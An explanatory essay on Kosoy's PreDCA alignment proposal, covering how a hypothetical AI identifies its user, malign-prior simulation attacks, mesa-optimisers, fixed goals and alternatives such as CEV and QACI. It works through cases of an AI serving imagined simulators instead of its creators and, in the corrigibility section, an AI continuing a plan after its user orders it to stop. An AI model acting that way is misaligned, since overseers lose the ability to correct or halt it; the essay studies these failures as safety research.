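G superimitates Ada only as she was before it began to influence her, so it has to identify when that influence began. It can do this with the same causal relation, by finding the first point on her timeline that its outputs affect.

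G still gets her whole policy this way, because her past identifies which program she is. Kosoy adds that G would have to choose between equivalent programs, probably by comparing their description lengths.

The boundary may fall well before Ada presses the switch. If she tests G on Monday and launches it on Friday, its outputs start affecting her on Monday. Even working out on paper what G would print for one input should count, because the theory concerns the results of computations, regardless of what carries them out. The boundary could move back by months, into the period when Ada was designing G. This matters little to her unless her goals changed in the meantime, for instance because building G taught her what she wanted from it.

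A reader of Soto's summary had a more practical worry, that somebody could destroy or forge the photographs, purchases and other traces G needs to reconstruct the past. Soto replied that tampering leaves traces of its own, and that an AI unable to work out what happened would probably be too weak to be very dangerous. The reader doubted that enough evidence would survive if someone blew up a lot of things at once. Soto's second point doesn't fully answer this doubt, because G might understand physics and engineering extremely well and still lack any record of what Ada wanted in 2015.

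### Does it still matter who could have prevented G?

When Kosoy first proposed the causal regions, she kept the precursor test because, she wrote, the AI could otherwise create a new agent and make that agent the nominal user. The 2023 steps leave the test out, and they may not need it for this purpose. As we saw with the helper program C, an agent whose existence depends on G's policy doesn't get onto G's list of agents. Such an agent also has no past from before G influenced it.

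An operator who had no say in G's creation could become its user. For example, Ada runs G for one minute on Thursday without watching it. On Friday she hires Edith, who talks to it for eight hours. If the early history extends into Friday, Edith is the only person in a tight loop with G and becomes its user.

Restoring the precursor test would probably not help Ada, because Edith passes it if she could have reached the building by Thursday and cut the power. Almost any adult who meets G in its first days would also pass. The test makes a clear difference only for people who came later. Suppose Ada shelves G after its first minute, and her grandson, born in the meantime, restarts it forty years later. The loop alone would make him the user, but he could not have prevented that first minute, so the two tests together would leave G with no user.

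Using the loop to select the user also gives up one of the main attractions of the precursor rule, under which Ben gained nothing by sitting in Ada's chair. Under the 2023 rule, if he is in her chair when G starts, he becomes the user and she gets nothing, even if she wrote every line of the program. A thief who steals a trained G that has never run also does better, because he can start it in his own room and have it to himself, whereas as a precursor he had to share it with Ada. The danger is brief, since nobody can join G's early history once it is over, but Ada has to guard the room until then.

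### Rooms with the wrong agents in them

Kosoy acknowledges in a footnote that the designers would have to set the threshold for agency correctly and make sure no other agents are in the room. Otherwise, she writes, they risk "the AI version of 'The Fly'", a film in which a scientist tests a teleporter without noticing the insect inside it.

A real fly should be easy to exclude because it scores poorly as an agent. A capable AI assistant that monitors G would be much harder to exclude. It can read each symbol within a millisecond and reply as quickly, so its loop with G is shorter and tighter than Ada's. If it also scores higher than Ada as an agent, no minimum score can exclude it and keep her. PreDCA could exclude the assistant as an earlier AI, but the 2023 steps include no such classification. Ada would have to keep the assistant away from G early in G's history, which may be inconvenient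 if she relies on it to test G.

G might also count one person as two users, because the bridge transform can produce duplicates such as Anti-Ada. Under the 2023 rule, G discards the hypothesis if a duplicate counts as a second user, so G has to merge duplicates before it counts users.

A related worry is that one human may consist of several agents with different goals. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that these agents might act as one through *superrationality*, cooperating because each expects the others to reason as it does. Kosoy would extend the framework only if modeling a human as a single agent proved inadequate.

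Distance alone is not a problem. If Ada starts G from another continent and watches it over a fast connection, the delay adds only a fraction of a second to the loop. A problem can arise if she schedules the launch and then boards a plane, because G's only contact for its first ten hours may be a technician who can see its status light and reach its power button. A strict threshold then leaves G with no user, and a lenient one makes the technician the user. The "nearest precursor" rule would also choose the technician, but if the building were empty, it would keep increasing t until Ada landed.

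Suppose a company starts two copies of G at once, one in a room with Ada and the other in a room with Ben. Kosoy and Appel's theory doesn't single out either copy, so G may find that it is in a tight loop with two people and discard the true hypothesis. Since the two rooms look different, G could instead count only the loop that matches the inputs it has received. One copy would then serve Ada and the other Ben.

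### Serving a group

If a team of five starts G together, the 2023 rule finds five users and discards the hypothesis. Kosoy assumed a single user for simplicity and left groups as an exercise for the reader. G could accept several users and combine their goals, but then the goals of a sixth person who slips into the room would be included too. Requiring exactly five users would prevent the sixth person from joining the full team, but not from replacing an absent member.

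*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* includes a stage in which the possible users from different hypotheses bargain with each other. Suppose Ada is the user in one hypothesis and Ben is the user in another, and each values G's first choice of policy at 10. Each also cares somewhat about what happens in the other's world. Someone who makes a concession in their own world loses 1 and gives the other person 3, so if both concede, each ends up with 10 − 1 + 3 = 12.

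Kosoy suggests Nash bargaining, which picks the policy with the largest product of gains over the first choice. Mutual concessions give 2 × 2 = 4. A lopsided plan worth 15 to Ada and 10.5 to Ben gives 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so G prefers the concessions. But if Ada and Ben are both users in the same hypothesis, G discards that hypothesis before bargaining.

Another way relies on superrational cooperation, which Kosoy's footnote on groups suggests among everyone who could affect the creation of this AI or a similar one. Suppose Ada and Ben are each building an AI, and only one of the two will prevail. If each AI would serve only its builder, Ada and Ben each have an even chance of getting 10 or nothing, which averages 5. If each AI would serve both of them, the result is worth 8 to each. When Ada expects Ben to reason as she does, she is in effect choosing for both, so she does better by choosing an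 AI that serves them both. G could then help Ben because cooperation is the best way to pursue Ada's goals, and G's definition would still need only one user.

This makes the power to prevent G matter again, and counts power over similar systems too. It might also remove much of the surplus. Ada's ancestors could not have made their choices depend on what an AI would later do for them, so they had nothing to offer in such a bargain. The official who issued the permit might have been able to do so. Kosoy doesn't specify how similar another AI must be or what share of the benefits each party would get. The footnote remains COSI's only provision for groups.

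Builders could also make promises to outsiders themselves. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy commits any superintelligent AI that is at least partly aligned with her to compensate, on her behalf, the humans and AIs who helped steer events towards outcomes she favours, unless it already represents them proportionally. She also proposes that a project able to build an aligned superintelligence alone commit to ensuring that nobody predictably regrets having supported it or not having opposed it. Neither promise is part of COSI. If Ada made promises like these and G served her alone, G would keep them only to the extent that the goals it inferred from her past gave it a reason to.

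## Could an imagined simulator count as the AI's creator?

All the tests for finding G's user choose among the agents in a hypothesis, and some of G's hypotheses may contain agents who don't exist. Suppose G considers a hypothesis in which beings in another universe are simulating Ada's office, including G. They could have prevented G's program from running by leaving their simulator off. Under this hypothesis they are precursors, so G would serve them if it gave the hypothesis enough weight.

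The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a powerful AI might take such a hypothesis very seriously. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) summarises his argument. The Solomonoff prior, which AIXI uses, favours short programs that generate the agent's inputs.

### Why a simulation can be the shorter explanation

To predict what an AIXI-like agent will see, a program needs both the laws of physics and a *bridge rule*, which specifies where in the universe the agent's inputs are and how to read them. The rule is long because it must pick out one computer on one planet and convert its voltages into pixels.

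Kosoy explained to Filan that simulators could make a shorter rule possible by writing the agent's inputs into whatever was easiest to describe in their own physics, such as their equivalent of electron spins. Suppose our laws take 500 bits and the bridge rule 400, while the simulators' laws take 600 bits and the rule for finding their record takes 200. The simulators need no separate description because they evolve under their own laws. The totals are 900 and 800 bits, so the simulation starts with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as much weight. Kosoy's own example also saved a hundred bits, and she said the AI would then be practically certain that it was in a simulation.

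This does not require any simulators to exist. The agent has a prior over every universe it can describe, inhabited or not, and works out what the imagined simulators would do next. One reader of Soto's summary of PreDCA thought that any safety proposal had to assume no superintelligence was simulating us. Soto replied that the danger is the same whether or not we are being simulated, because it comes from what the AI believes.

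An agent with this belief would expect the simulators to interfere when it suited them. In Kosoy's example, the agent concludes that something wonderful will happen if it replaces itself with a certain other program, and something horrible if it doesn't. Nothing wonderful happens, but the hypothesis is refuted only after the agent has replaced itself. Filan pointed out that the agent might never test a severe enough threat, because it would always comply.

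A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* objected that malign hypotheses would lose their influence because, given enough data, Solomonoff's method predicts as well as the best program in any computable world. But this guarantee fails when the world responds to the predictor's outputs, as Ada's office responds to G. Christiano added that imagined simulators could behave perfectly until an important decision for which the agent would get no feedback in time.

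The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different problem in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior, so beings inside a computable universe could neither use it nor simulate anyone who did. Kosoy thinks the danger doesn't depend on this particular prior and requires only an agent that favours simple explanations, describes the world in terms of its own inputs, and can reason about which civilisations other universes would produce. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* likewise makes a more general argument that doesn't rely on the Solomonoff prior.

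The size of the simulators' advantage is much less clear. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) now accepts that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but lists what the other universe would need: simple laws, intelligent life that arises fairly quickly, and inhabitants who have enormous computing power and care a great deal about influencing other universes. Even then, Wyeth doesn't expect the simulation to beat the alternatives by much, and he expects it to lose weight as time passes without interference. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. He and Kosoy disagree about how long certain descriptions would be, and nobody has written those descriptions down.

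### What changes when the bridge rule goes

Kosoy and Appel's theory has no bridge rules, because G looks for its own program in a world described from outside. Without them, our universe in the example takes 500 bits to describe and the simulators' takes 600, so the true hypothesis is now simpler. But if the simulators' laws took only 480 bits, the simulation hypothesis would start with about a million times as much weight as the true one. Kosoy says that physicalism removes the astronomical advantage of malign hypotheses but doesn't eliminate them.

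Christiano doubted that this was enough. Simulators would mostly simulate minds that make important decisions, so their hypothesis has a further advantage in explaining why an agent finds itself making one. He also noted that methods that make an AI hold back when plausible hypotheses disagree have only a small margin. If a malign hypothesis is more than about 30 bits simpler than the true one, it gets over 99.9999999% of the weight, leaving too little disagreement to make the AI hold back.

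Kosoy asked in reply what a simulation could explain about the laws of physics that the true hypothesis could not. She allowed that an AI would be right to see evidence of a simulation if, for example, the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, had exactly the value that simulators would prefer. Ada would have the same evidence, so G would not be making a mistake unique to machines.

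### From a false belief to a false principal

The precursor rule makes a false belief of this kind more dangerous. Another AI might be wrong about what will happen but still want to help Ada, whereas G would also be wrong about whom to help.

Kosoy illustrates this with a story about seven wizards who summon a being of godlike intelligence to save their world. The being wants to help whoever summoned it. It easily learns the laws of that world, but can't explain why it is itself and not, say, a milkmaid. It concludes that simulators chose its point of view, decides they are its real summoners, and tries to satisfy them instead of the wizards.

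A reader replied that people in this position would stay loyal to the person in front of them, and that an AI could stop and ask whenever its motives conflicted. Kosoy answered that an AI that stopped for every slight conflict would never do anything, while one that ignored slight conflicts would act on the malign hypothesis, because it would consider the wizards' claim negligible. Her answer assumes the astronomical odds that bridge rules produce, so stopping to ask may work better for a physicalist AI.

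### Screening the precursors

PreDCA's original defence is its classification step, which discards any hypothesis that contains a malign precursor. G needs to recognise only one of the simulators to reject their whole universe.

A civilisation that can simulate Ada's planet should stand out for its intelligence and computing power, two of the measures Kosoy suggested for this step. She would supplement the rough model of humans with whatever people know about other AIs, so that G does not mistake an earlier AI for a simulator. She counts the step among the plan's main weaknesses because a good enough classifier needs knowledge from outside computer science.

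She aims for the classifier to catch most malign simulation hypotheses, measured by their total weight. Whether "most" is enough depends on how much weight the prior gives them. If they start with as much total weight as the true hypothesis and the classifier misses a millionth of it, what remains hardly affects G's plans. If they start with 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight as the true hypothesis, the same miss rate leaves them with about 2⁸⁰ times as much, and G still serves the simulators despite the classifier.

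Soto doubted that a model of human thinking would help much. G searches a vast range of hypotheses, including some with simulators who resemble humans as closely as necessary. The model also couldn't describe what humans are made of, only how they compute, because G may represent physics in terms that its designers can't match to neurons and cells. Simulators who really were human, such as distant descendants studying their ancestors, would count as benign by definition.

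Screening also depends on the precursor test, which simulators can fail just as Ada does. A malign hypothesis gets its weight from being short, so it will often consist of simple laws and a starting state that determine everything the simulators do. If the simulators fail the test for that reason, and no coarser hypothesis reveals them, they never reach the classifier. G would then not serve them as precursors, but it would keep their hypothesis and act on its predictions.

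### Would Ada believe it too?

Kosoy also suggested that PreDCA might be safe without a classifier. Her idea extends Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two Bayesian agents who start with the same prior cannot have common knowledge that they assign different probabilities to an event (Brandenburger, Contreras-Tejada and colleagues, *Agreement and Disagreement in a Non-Classical World*, 2023). Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows, and so on.

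Agents like AIXI can disagree even if their priors have identical formulas, because each agent's prior is about its own inputs. Simulators would have more reason to target a powerful AI like G than a programmer like Ada, so G would find the simulation more plausible than Ada would. If both came to believe in simulators, Ada would probably believe in ones with a motive to simulate her point of view, and G in different ones with a motive to simulate its own.

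In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents don't have this problem. According to her Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, two such agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

Suppose G watches Ada through a camera all day. Simulators who want to fool G have to simulate Ada too, or G will notice that something is wrong. If Ada is also a physicalist, she regards herself as a program and accepts that she may be wherever that program runs, including in such a simulation. She should therefore give the simulation about as much weight as G does.

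Under the conjecture, G may believe in some simulations, but not in one that Ada would have good reason to reject. This fits the standard in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, which counts an AI as aligned if it does what is best according to the user's goals and beliefs. G could still do better than Ada by starting from her beliefs and adding evidence that she lacks.

Under the bare precursor rule, agreement alone would not protect Ada, because a hypothesis that contains a simulated Ada also contains her simulators, who could have prevented G's creation. Agreement protects her only when combined with a test of causal closeness. Simulators who just watch fail this test because they are not in a tight causal loop with G. If they exchange signals with G as quickly as Ada does, G finds more than one user and discards the hypothesis.

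### The assumptions behind agreement

An earlier version of the conjecture listed its conditions more fully. The two agents must live in the same universe, have no privileged place in it, see the same things and start from compatible priors. They may also need similar goals.

Ada and G might not meet all of these. G may read millions of documents that Ada never sees, so it is harder to say that they share most of their evidence. Kosoy considers it unclear whether humans are physicalist agents at all. She hopes that Ada's prior and G's will differ no more than two reasonable measures of simplicity do. Enough evidence would normally overcome a difference of that size, but G might make an irreversible mistake first. She suggests that the protocol may have to rely more on the prior that G infers from the user's behaviour.

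Requiring similar goals would make the argument circular. G is supposed to acquire Ada's goals by identifying her correctly, which depends on having the right beliefs, but the theorem would guarantee those beliefs only if G already shared her goals. Kosoy recognised that this might make the result a useless tautology.

She also saw a possible way out. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get the best joint result if both cooperate, but each does better individually by defecting. Researchers have studied programs called FairBots, which cooperate if they can prove that the other player will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two FairBots can each prove that the other will cooperate, and so both do, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Kosoy hoped that something vaguely similar would let Ada's and G's goals and beliefs come to match, but she didn't work out how.

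Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture since. In the discussion of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy said she had neither a proof nor a statement of the theorem, and the 2023 version is still informal. According to a footnote in that version, her theory has no rule for updating beliefs, so an agent's beliefs after seeing the evidence are not well defined in general. Her later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists new results on quantum mechanics, learning and bargaining, but none on agreement. In her funding application for CORAL, Kosoy still describes formal proofs about alignment protocols as something the theory will ultimately make possible.

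Aumann's proof may not help much. Brandenburger and colleagues warn that his theorem is a result in classical probability theory, so one can't assume it holds for quantum phenomena. Kosoy's theory departs from classical probability in another way, by allowing Knightian uncertainty, and would need its own proof.

### Could simulators come between Ada and G?

In his critique of PreDCA, Soto argued that the plan still relied on removing bad hypotheses from an enormous search. Kosoy replied that she no longer thought the plan needed to do this or to model human thinking. They then discussed whether simulators could defeat the test that identifies the user.

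Soto suggested that simulators could get closer to G than Ada is. They might slow the simulation down, read G's output before the simulated Ada sees it, and answer through microscopic changes in what G perceives. Kosoy replied that being closest would not help the simulators while Ada was also within the threshold, because G would then discard the hypothesis.

Soto then asked whether the simulators could also push Ada outside the limit, which would leave them as the only user. Kosoy thought they couldn't, because the simulation has to match everything G would see in reality, so it must compute G responding to Ada as she responds to G. Soto pointed out that G can't observe every detail, so the simulators could slow the signals in some part of Ada's brain that G has never examined. Kosoy answered that a small delay wouldn't be enough. If Ada usually answers in three seconds and the limit is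 ten, the simulators would have to hide a delay of more than seven seconds from a camera pointed at her.

Kosoy was more concerned about a crude simulation of the user. Simulators might compute only what G can observe of Ada, such as her face, voice and typing. If this simulated Ada is too simple to count as an agent, the simulators could be the only user, and G would keep the hypothesis and serve them. Kosoy suggested changing the agent detector to accept crude versions of people. The simulated Ada would then count as a second user, and G would discard the hypothesis.

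The change may be unnecessary. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that the stand-in has to be good enough that G doesn't notice the difference. If G talks to Ada for years, a convincing stand-in would have to share most of her knowledge and desires. Kosoy thought that any adequate stand-in might be an agent with goals similar to the real person's. This seems less likely if the simulators need to fool G for only an hour, until G does something irreversible. But when no simulation is involved, a detector that accepts crude agents might count a simple chatbot in Ada's office as a second user, and G would then discard the true hypothesis.

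Soto doubted more broadly that any procedure made by humans could rule out every attack in so large a space. Kosoy compared the problem to cryptography, where protocols can be secure against a vast space of attacks without anyone listing them. Such security depends on the assumptions of the mathematical model and usually on unproved conjectures about which problems are hard. Soto accepted that the variety of attacks didn't make a defence impossible. Kosoy needs a result of this kind for G, but she does not yet have the precise definitions of an attack and of security that cryptographers work with.

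### Hostile optimisers in the search itself

So far, the threat has come from agents described in G's hypotheses. A *mesa-optimiser* is a process that arises inside a learning system and pursues its own goals. Kosoy suspected that in PreDCA such a process could arise only within a hypothesis, because G learns hypotheses and then calculates its policy from them. If so, anything that removed malign hypotheses would also remove mesa-optimisers.

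Soto objected that no real machine can check every hypothesis, so it needs shortcuts for finding good ones. A mesa-optimiser could arise in the code for those shortcuts and favour hypotheses that are slightly wrong about Ada in ways that suit the mesa-optimiser. Screening the hypotheses would not find it, because none of them would contain it.

Kosoy replied that G would use an algorithm with a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it converges on the correct hypothesis with high probability. Such proofs already exist for some simpler learning methods. She treated code that hacks the computer running it as a separate danger. The designers would have to give G reasonable expectations about which programs are risky, so that it neither runs code recklessly nor avoids running any at all. Soto said he had underestimated the role of mathematical guarantees in her plan.

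Readers of Soto's summary raised the problem again. One argued that an imperfect search for a good policy also selects for whatever is good at surviving the search, which may include hostile optimisers. Soto, who had first described the errors of such a search as random noise, conceded the point. He added that the enormous space of possible AI designs might reappear as an enormous space of possible shortcuts. The reader concluded that PreDCA assumes a future theory of learning will solve the general problem of mesa-optimisers, and itself deals only with the simulations that its preference for simple hypotheses encourages. Soto also found the solution underwhelming without that theory, and said people should be suspicious of optimism about it until Kosoy made her reasons public.

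The objection is strongest against neural networks. Kosoy acknowledges that they may have no clear line between learning about the world and choosing what to do. She believes deep learning has guarantees of the right general kind, but nobody knows what they are. Researchers would have to discover those guarantees and modify them, or invent a different algorithm that provides the ones G needs.

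## Should an AI serve the people who could have stopped it?

Suppose G rules out every imagined simulator and correctly lists the people who could have prevented its creation. Whether G should serve them depends on what the list is for.

Ada might use the list to identify herself to G. In that case, she has already decided that G should serve her, and she needs a description that fits her and is hard to fake. A phone similarly recognises its owner by her face, but her face isn't why the phone belongs to her. Alternatively, the power to prevent G might itself give people a claim on it, so that G would owe them something because they could have stopped it and didn't.

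Kosoy mostly treats the test as a way to identify whom the AI should serve, rather than a reason to serve them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* first assumes there is one human we want the AI to imitate, then uses causality to find that person. PreDCA is harder to classify because in its basic form it serves every human precursor, but Kosoy gave no argument that they deserve it. Her footnote about cooperation among everyone who could affect the AI's creation comes closest to treating the power to prevent G as a claim to be served.

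Many of the earlier objections depend on which of these views we take. If the test is a pointer, it errs by picking out the electrician as well as Ada, and requiring a tight causal loop fixes that. If instead the power to prevent G creates a claim, requiring the loop doesn't help, because the electrician could have stopped G just as surely from across town. A hypothesis that fixes Ada's choice is a problem only for the pointer view, because it stops G from recognising her but doesn't change what she could have done. The thief who runs a G that Ada had shelved is a problem on both views, since the pointer leads to the wrong person and the thief gains a claim by stealing.

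Complaints about fairness count against the claim that an AI should serve the people who could have stopped it. If the test only identifies those people, anyone G ignores should complain to Ada, who chose to build an AI that serves her alone. Her choice can be selfish even if the test identifies her perfectly.

### Who is left out

Farah, a nurse in another country, believes G will be dangerous. She writes to Ada's company, joins a protest and gives her savings to a lawsuit, which fails. Nothing she could have done would have kept G from running, so she isn't a precursor. The electrician is a precursor, even though she has never heard of G and wouldn't care about it.

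Suppose G gives Ada and the electrician half the weight each. One plan is worth 10 to Ada and harms Farah by 100. Another is worth 9 to Ada and doesn't harm Farah. The electrician is indifferent between them, so the weighted totals are 5 and 4.5, and G takes the first plan. Farah's safety therefore depends on how much Ada cares about strangers. If Ada counts a tenth of Farah's loss as her own, the first plan is worth nothing to her and G takes the second.

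Farah could gain a claim by moving next door to the substation, because she could then break in and cut the electricity, even if she never would. The rule gives weight to a capacity for sabotage but none to a sincere objection from someone who couldn't have prevented G. Applying the rule to groups doesn't help her much, because the groups that could have prevented G also include nearly everyone else, even people who wanted it built.

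The electrician's claim is weak for a different reason. She had a duty to leave the power on, and we don't usually owe people a share of what we make just because they didn't wreck it. Nobody thinks aliens who could have invaded Earth long ago have earned a share in everything humans have done since. The official who approved the data centre has a better claim if he could legally have refused, as does a landlord who let Ada use the building. A rule that counted only people who could rightfully have said no would be fairer, but G would have to understand permits and property to apply it.

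People born after G's launch never count, because nothing they do can affect whether it ran. A customer who signs up three years later may pay for G's servers and rely on its advice about her health, but neither gives her a claim on it. Most small children had no power over G either, though Ada's two-year-old might be an exception if a tantrum would have made Ada give up the project. If G runs for 130 years, everyone it serves will be dead.

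One could reply that Ada and the other precursors care about their descendants, so G will look after those descendants too. Farah had the same protection, and it protects people only as much as the precursors care about them.

### The bargaining argument

The best argument for favouring creators is that they wouldn't create anything otherwise. Kosoy's standard for an aligned AI in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* relies on a similar idea, that a person choosing which AI to run would rationally choose one that pursues her own goals.

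Suppose building G costs Ada 3, and having all of G's effort would be worth 10 to her. If G devotes a share s of its effort to her, she builds it only if

10s > 3, so s > 0.3.

If G had to divide its effort equally among eight billion people, Ada wouldn't build it, and the people who would have benefited from its side effects would get nothing. Those people therefore have a reason to agree in advance that G may favour her.

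This argument supports giving Ada a share of G in return for her work, but not the whole of it. Any share above 0.3 is enough to get G built, and the argument doesn't settle who should have the rest. If Ben would build the same program for a share of 0.2, the others have no reason to offer Ada more than that. The argument also offers nothing to Farah, who thinks the world would be better without G no matter what share she received.

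It also doesn't cover people who merely failed to interfere. The electrician leaves the power on regardless of what G does, so G doesn't have to offer her anything. Serving everyone in her position might even prevent G from existing, because if 10,000 people could each stop it and each received 0.01% of its effort, none would be left for Ada.

Now suppose the electrician learns about G and threatens to cut the power unless it serves her. Her inaction then depends on how G will treat her, and serving her might be better for G than losing the power. But if people know that G gives in to such threats, anyone who can cut the power has a reason to threaten to. Ada's refusal to work for nothing is different because without her there would be nothing to share, whereas the work would have continued without the electrician's threat. To tell the two apart, G needs to know what each person would have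 done if no bargain had been possible, which the precursor test doesn't take into account.

The argument does cover an official who was free to refuse the permit and granted it because he expected G to benefit his town. This suggests a narrower rule: a person has a claim only if their decision depended on how they expected G to treat them. This rule excludes the electrician but not the official. It would also exclude Ada if she loves programming so much that she would have built G for no reward, which seems a poor way to treat a generous creator.

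Kosoy proposes a commitment that nobody should predictably regret not having opposed a project. This suits bystanders better. If the electrician's life would be worth 2 to her without G, the commitment keeps it at 2 or more and gives her no control over G's plans. Read literally, though, it doesn't protect people in Farah's position, whose opposition would have changed nothing. They have no reason to regret staying silent, however badly G treats them.

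### Goals fixed at the start

Even if the terms are fair when G starts, they may not stay fair, because G takes its goals from the user's life before G began to influence her. Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, granted that the result need not be crude. For example, if Ada wants later generations to make their own decisions, G will let them. He still expected PreDCA to leave "an indelible fingerprint on the future", because its goals would come from messy human behaviour. He doubted that any theory could reliably separate what nearly everyone wants from the quirks of one civilisation, so G might preserve a quirk with terrible consequences.

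Some of what G preserves could come from its designers instead of its user. Kosoy and Appel's theory doesn't count how many copies of a program are running. Suppose Ada believes that a thousand identical simulations of a person in pain are worse than one. G can't represent the difference, so it can't act on her belief, and no later generation could persuade it to. Soto expected such conflicts even if the theory were right about copies, because users would keep their ordinary intuitions.

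*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a more general objection to describing people's values with utility functions. Some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. If Ada can't say how much of her privacy is worth a year of her mother's life, any number G infers is partly invented, and G would keep using it after she died. Kosoy replies in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that asking whether an AI is good for us already assumes that we have more or less definite values. She compares such values to the Sun's centre of mass, which physicists use without being able to say exactly which particles belong to the Sun. The comparison is reasonable when the vagueness is small next to the quantities that matter, which may not be the case with privacy and a parent's life.

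According to Soto, Kosoy thinks that some fixing of goals is inevitable and that plans to leave the hard decisions to future humanity are unlikely to work, so she looks for the best goals to fix. In her reply to him, she said she didn't consider the fixing of goals a meaningful concern. Soto took her to mean that she wants her present preferences, which may include the long-term flourishing of humanity, to be satisfied, and that she recognises no standard independent of them that the future could fail to meet. She didn't dispute his reading.

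Tamsin Leake, a researcher at the alignment organisation Orthogonal, defends fixed goals in more detail. Leake argues that a reasonable person who could ask an AI for anything would ask for a world in which people can reflect on their values and philosophy can continue, not one in which everyone is made to watch the most popular television show of 2023. That person would want to fix how their own values may change, so that they could never come to want everybody to suffer as much as possible.

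This answer depends heavily on what "reasonable" means. People disagree about what to believe and also about how to change their minds. If Ada most firmly believes that one sacred book settles every moral question, G will preserve that conviction, and her grandchildren will have to live with it.

Kosoy herself listed a related weakness of PreDCA. Once G is confident that it has found the right people, it will defer to them only as far as the goals it inferred require. Suppose G's plan is worth 10 to Ada if G has understood her goals and −20 if it hasn't, and stopping is worth 6 either way. If p is the probability that G has misunderstood her, it continues as long as

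10(1 − p) − 20p > 6, so p < 0.133.

Ada orders G to stop. If her order raises p from 0.01 to 0.05, the plan is still worth 8.5 and G carries on. If it raises p to 0.2, the plan is worth only 4 and G stops. G treats her order only as evidence about what the earlier Ada wanted.

Researchers call an AI's willingness to accept correction or shutdown *corrigibility*. Kosoy accepts its absence partly because she finds the concept unnatural and underspecified, and therefore hard to define and build. She suspects even a perfect theory might show the question to be confused instead of answering it. She is more hopeful about narrower guarantees, such as her "Hippocratic principle", meant to stop an AI from making catastrophic mistakes out of ignorance. She also hopes better tools for examining an AI's beliefs would reduce the danger.

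With those tools, Ada could check whom G had selected before giving it any power. The complaint about definitions is less persuasive, since Kosoy also thinks the definition of a precursor may have major conceptual holes. Corrigibility matters most when the rest of the design has failed. If G has wrongly selected Ben and Ada orders it to stop, it learns only what one of Ben's colleagues wants.

### Other ways to name principals

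Including more people doesn't automatically solve the problem of fixed goals. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* asks readers to imagine that a small group has gained the power to steer the future, and to look for a workable way to use that power that wouldn't be deeply tragic. It rejects settling everything at once by a binding vote of all humanity. It expects people who seriously attempt the exercise to reinvent ideas that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had decades ago.

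In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should serve all of humanity by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and acting where those wishes agree. One of his reasons was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over who programs the AI. Under this proposal, Farah counts as much as Ada, and nobody gets a larger share for living near a substation. Ada might still be willing to build such an AI, because some benefits, such as a cure for her disease, are worth as much to her when everyone else gets them too.

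The weakness is that nobody knows how to define the extrapolation. Two ways of improving Ada's thinking might lead to different wishes, and somebody has to choose between them. Including everyone also means including people with cruel desires. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* mentions sociopaths and sadists as a reason to doubt that human preferences are the right target. Yudkowsky would hope that a sadist who knew more would want something else, but nothing guarantees it. Soto nevertheless called PreDCA probably the most serious attempt to make something like this proposal workable, since a method that finds agents and infers their goals could supply the starting point for the extrapolation.

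Seth Baum writes in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that designers of any such plan must decide who has *standing* (whose views count), how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. He argues that they can't leave these decisions to the AI, because it needs answers before it can consult anyone. The candidates for standing include children, future generations, animals and AI systems, and G itself may be one of them. Dale and Saad note that if an AI's own interests matter morally, aligning it with other people's goals might violate its rights. Baum is limited as a guide for G because he doesn't say who should have standing. The precursor rule gives it to whoever had the power to interfere.

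Leake's own plan, QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), would have an AI serve one person as they were at one recorded moment. Leake took the idea of serving a user in the AI's past from PreDCA, but wanted a more reliable way to find the human, because PreDCA's search for precursors might select a nearby fly or evolution. Before the AI starts, a computer generates a random file several gigabytes long, and a person reads it immediately and records an answer. A file that long is very unlikely to occur anywhere else by chance, so the AI can use it to find that moment in its model of the world.

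In reality the person sees only noise in the file. The AI works out what she would have written if it had contained a request for an action that would save the world. Her answer goes into the file as the next question, and this repeats until she writes that she has finished and supplies a formula for scoring the AI's possible actions. The AI never writes a question, so it can't manipulate her into giving an easy answer.

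A thief who steals the finished program can't change whom it serves, since the file is already part of its goal. But the file only identifies a moment, so if Ben sits in the chair that day, the AI serves him. QACI also requires the AI to suppose that the file had different contents while the rest of the world stayed the same. This raises some of the same difficulties as supposing that Ada made a different choice. Finally, whether everyone else gets what they hope for depends on what one person would write.

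AI companies already rank people by role, which is a much simpler method. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users who talk to it. Claude should generally trust them in that order, with some exceptions. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* similarly ranks the company's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'.

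Under a ranking like this, a customer who signs up three years after launch becomes a principal when she starts using the model. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should withdraw its help if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, so a thief doesn't become a principal as long as the model notices the theft. Electricians and grandparents aren't in the ranking. The drawback is that a role is also a label, like the name in G's configuration file, so whoever controls the system that assigns roles can change whom the model obeys.

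| Rule | Farah | The electrician | People born later | A thief who runs a shelved G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precursors | no | yes | no | yes |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | yes | yes | only if living people wish it | yes, as one among billions |
| QACI | only if the recorded person wishes it | only if the recorded person wishes it | only if the recorded person wishes it | no, if Ada made the recording |
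| Ranking by role | no | no | yes, when they use G | no, if G detects the theft |

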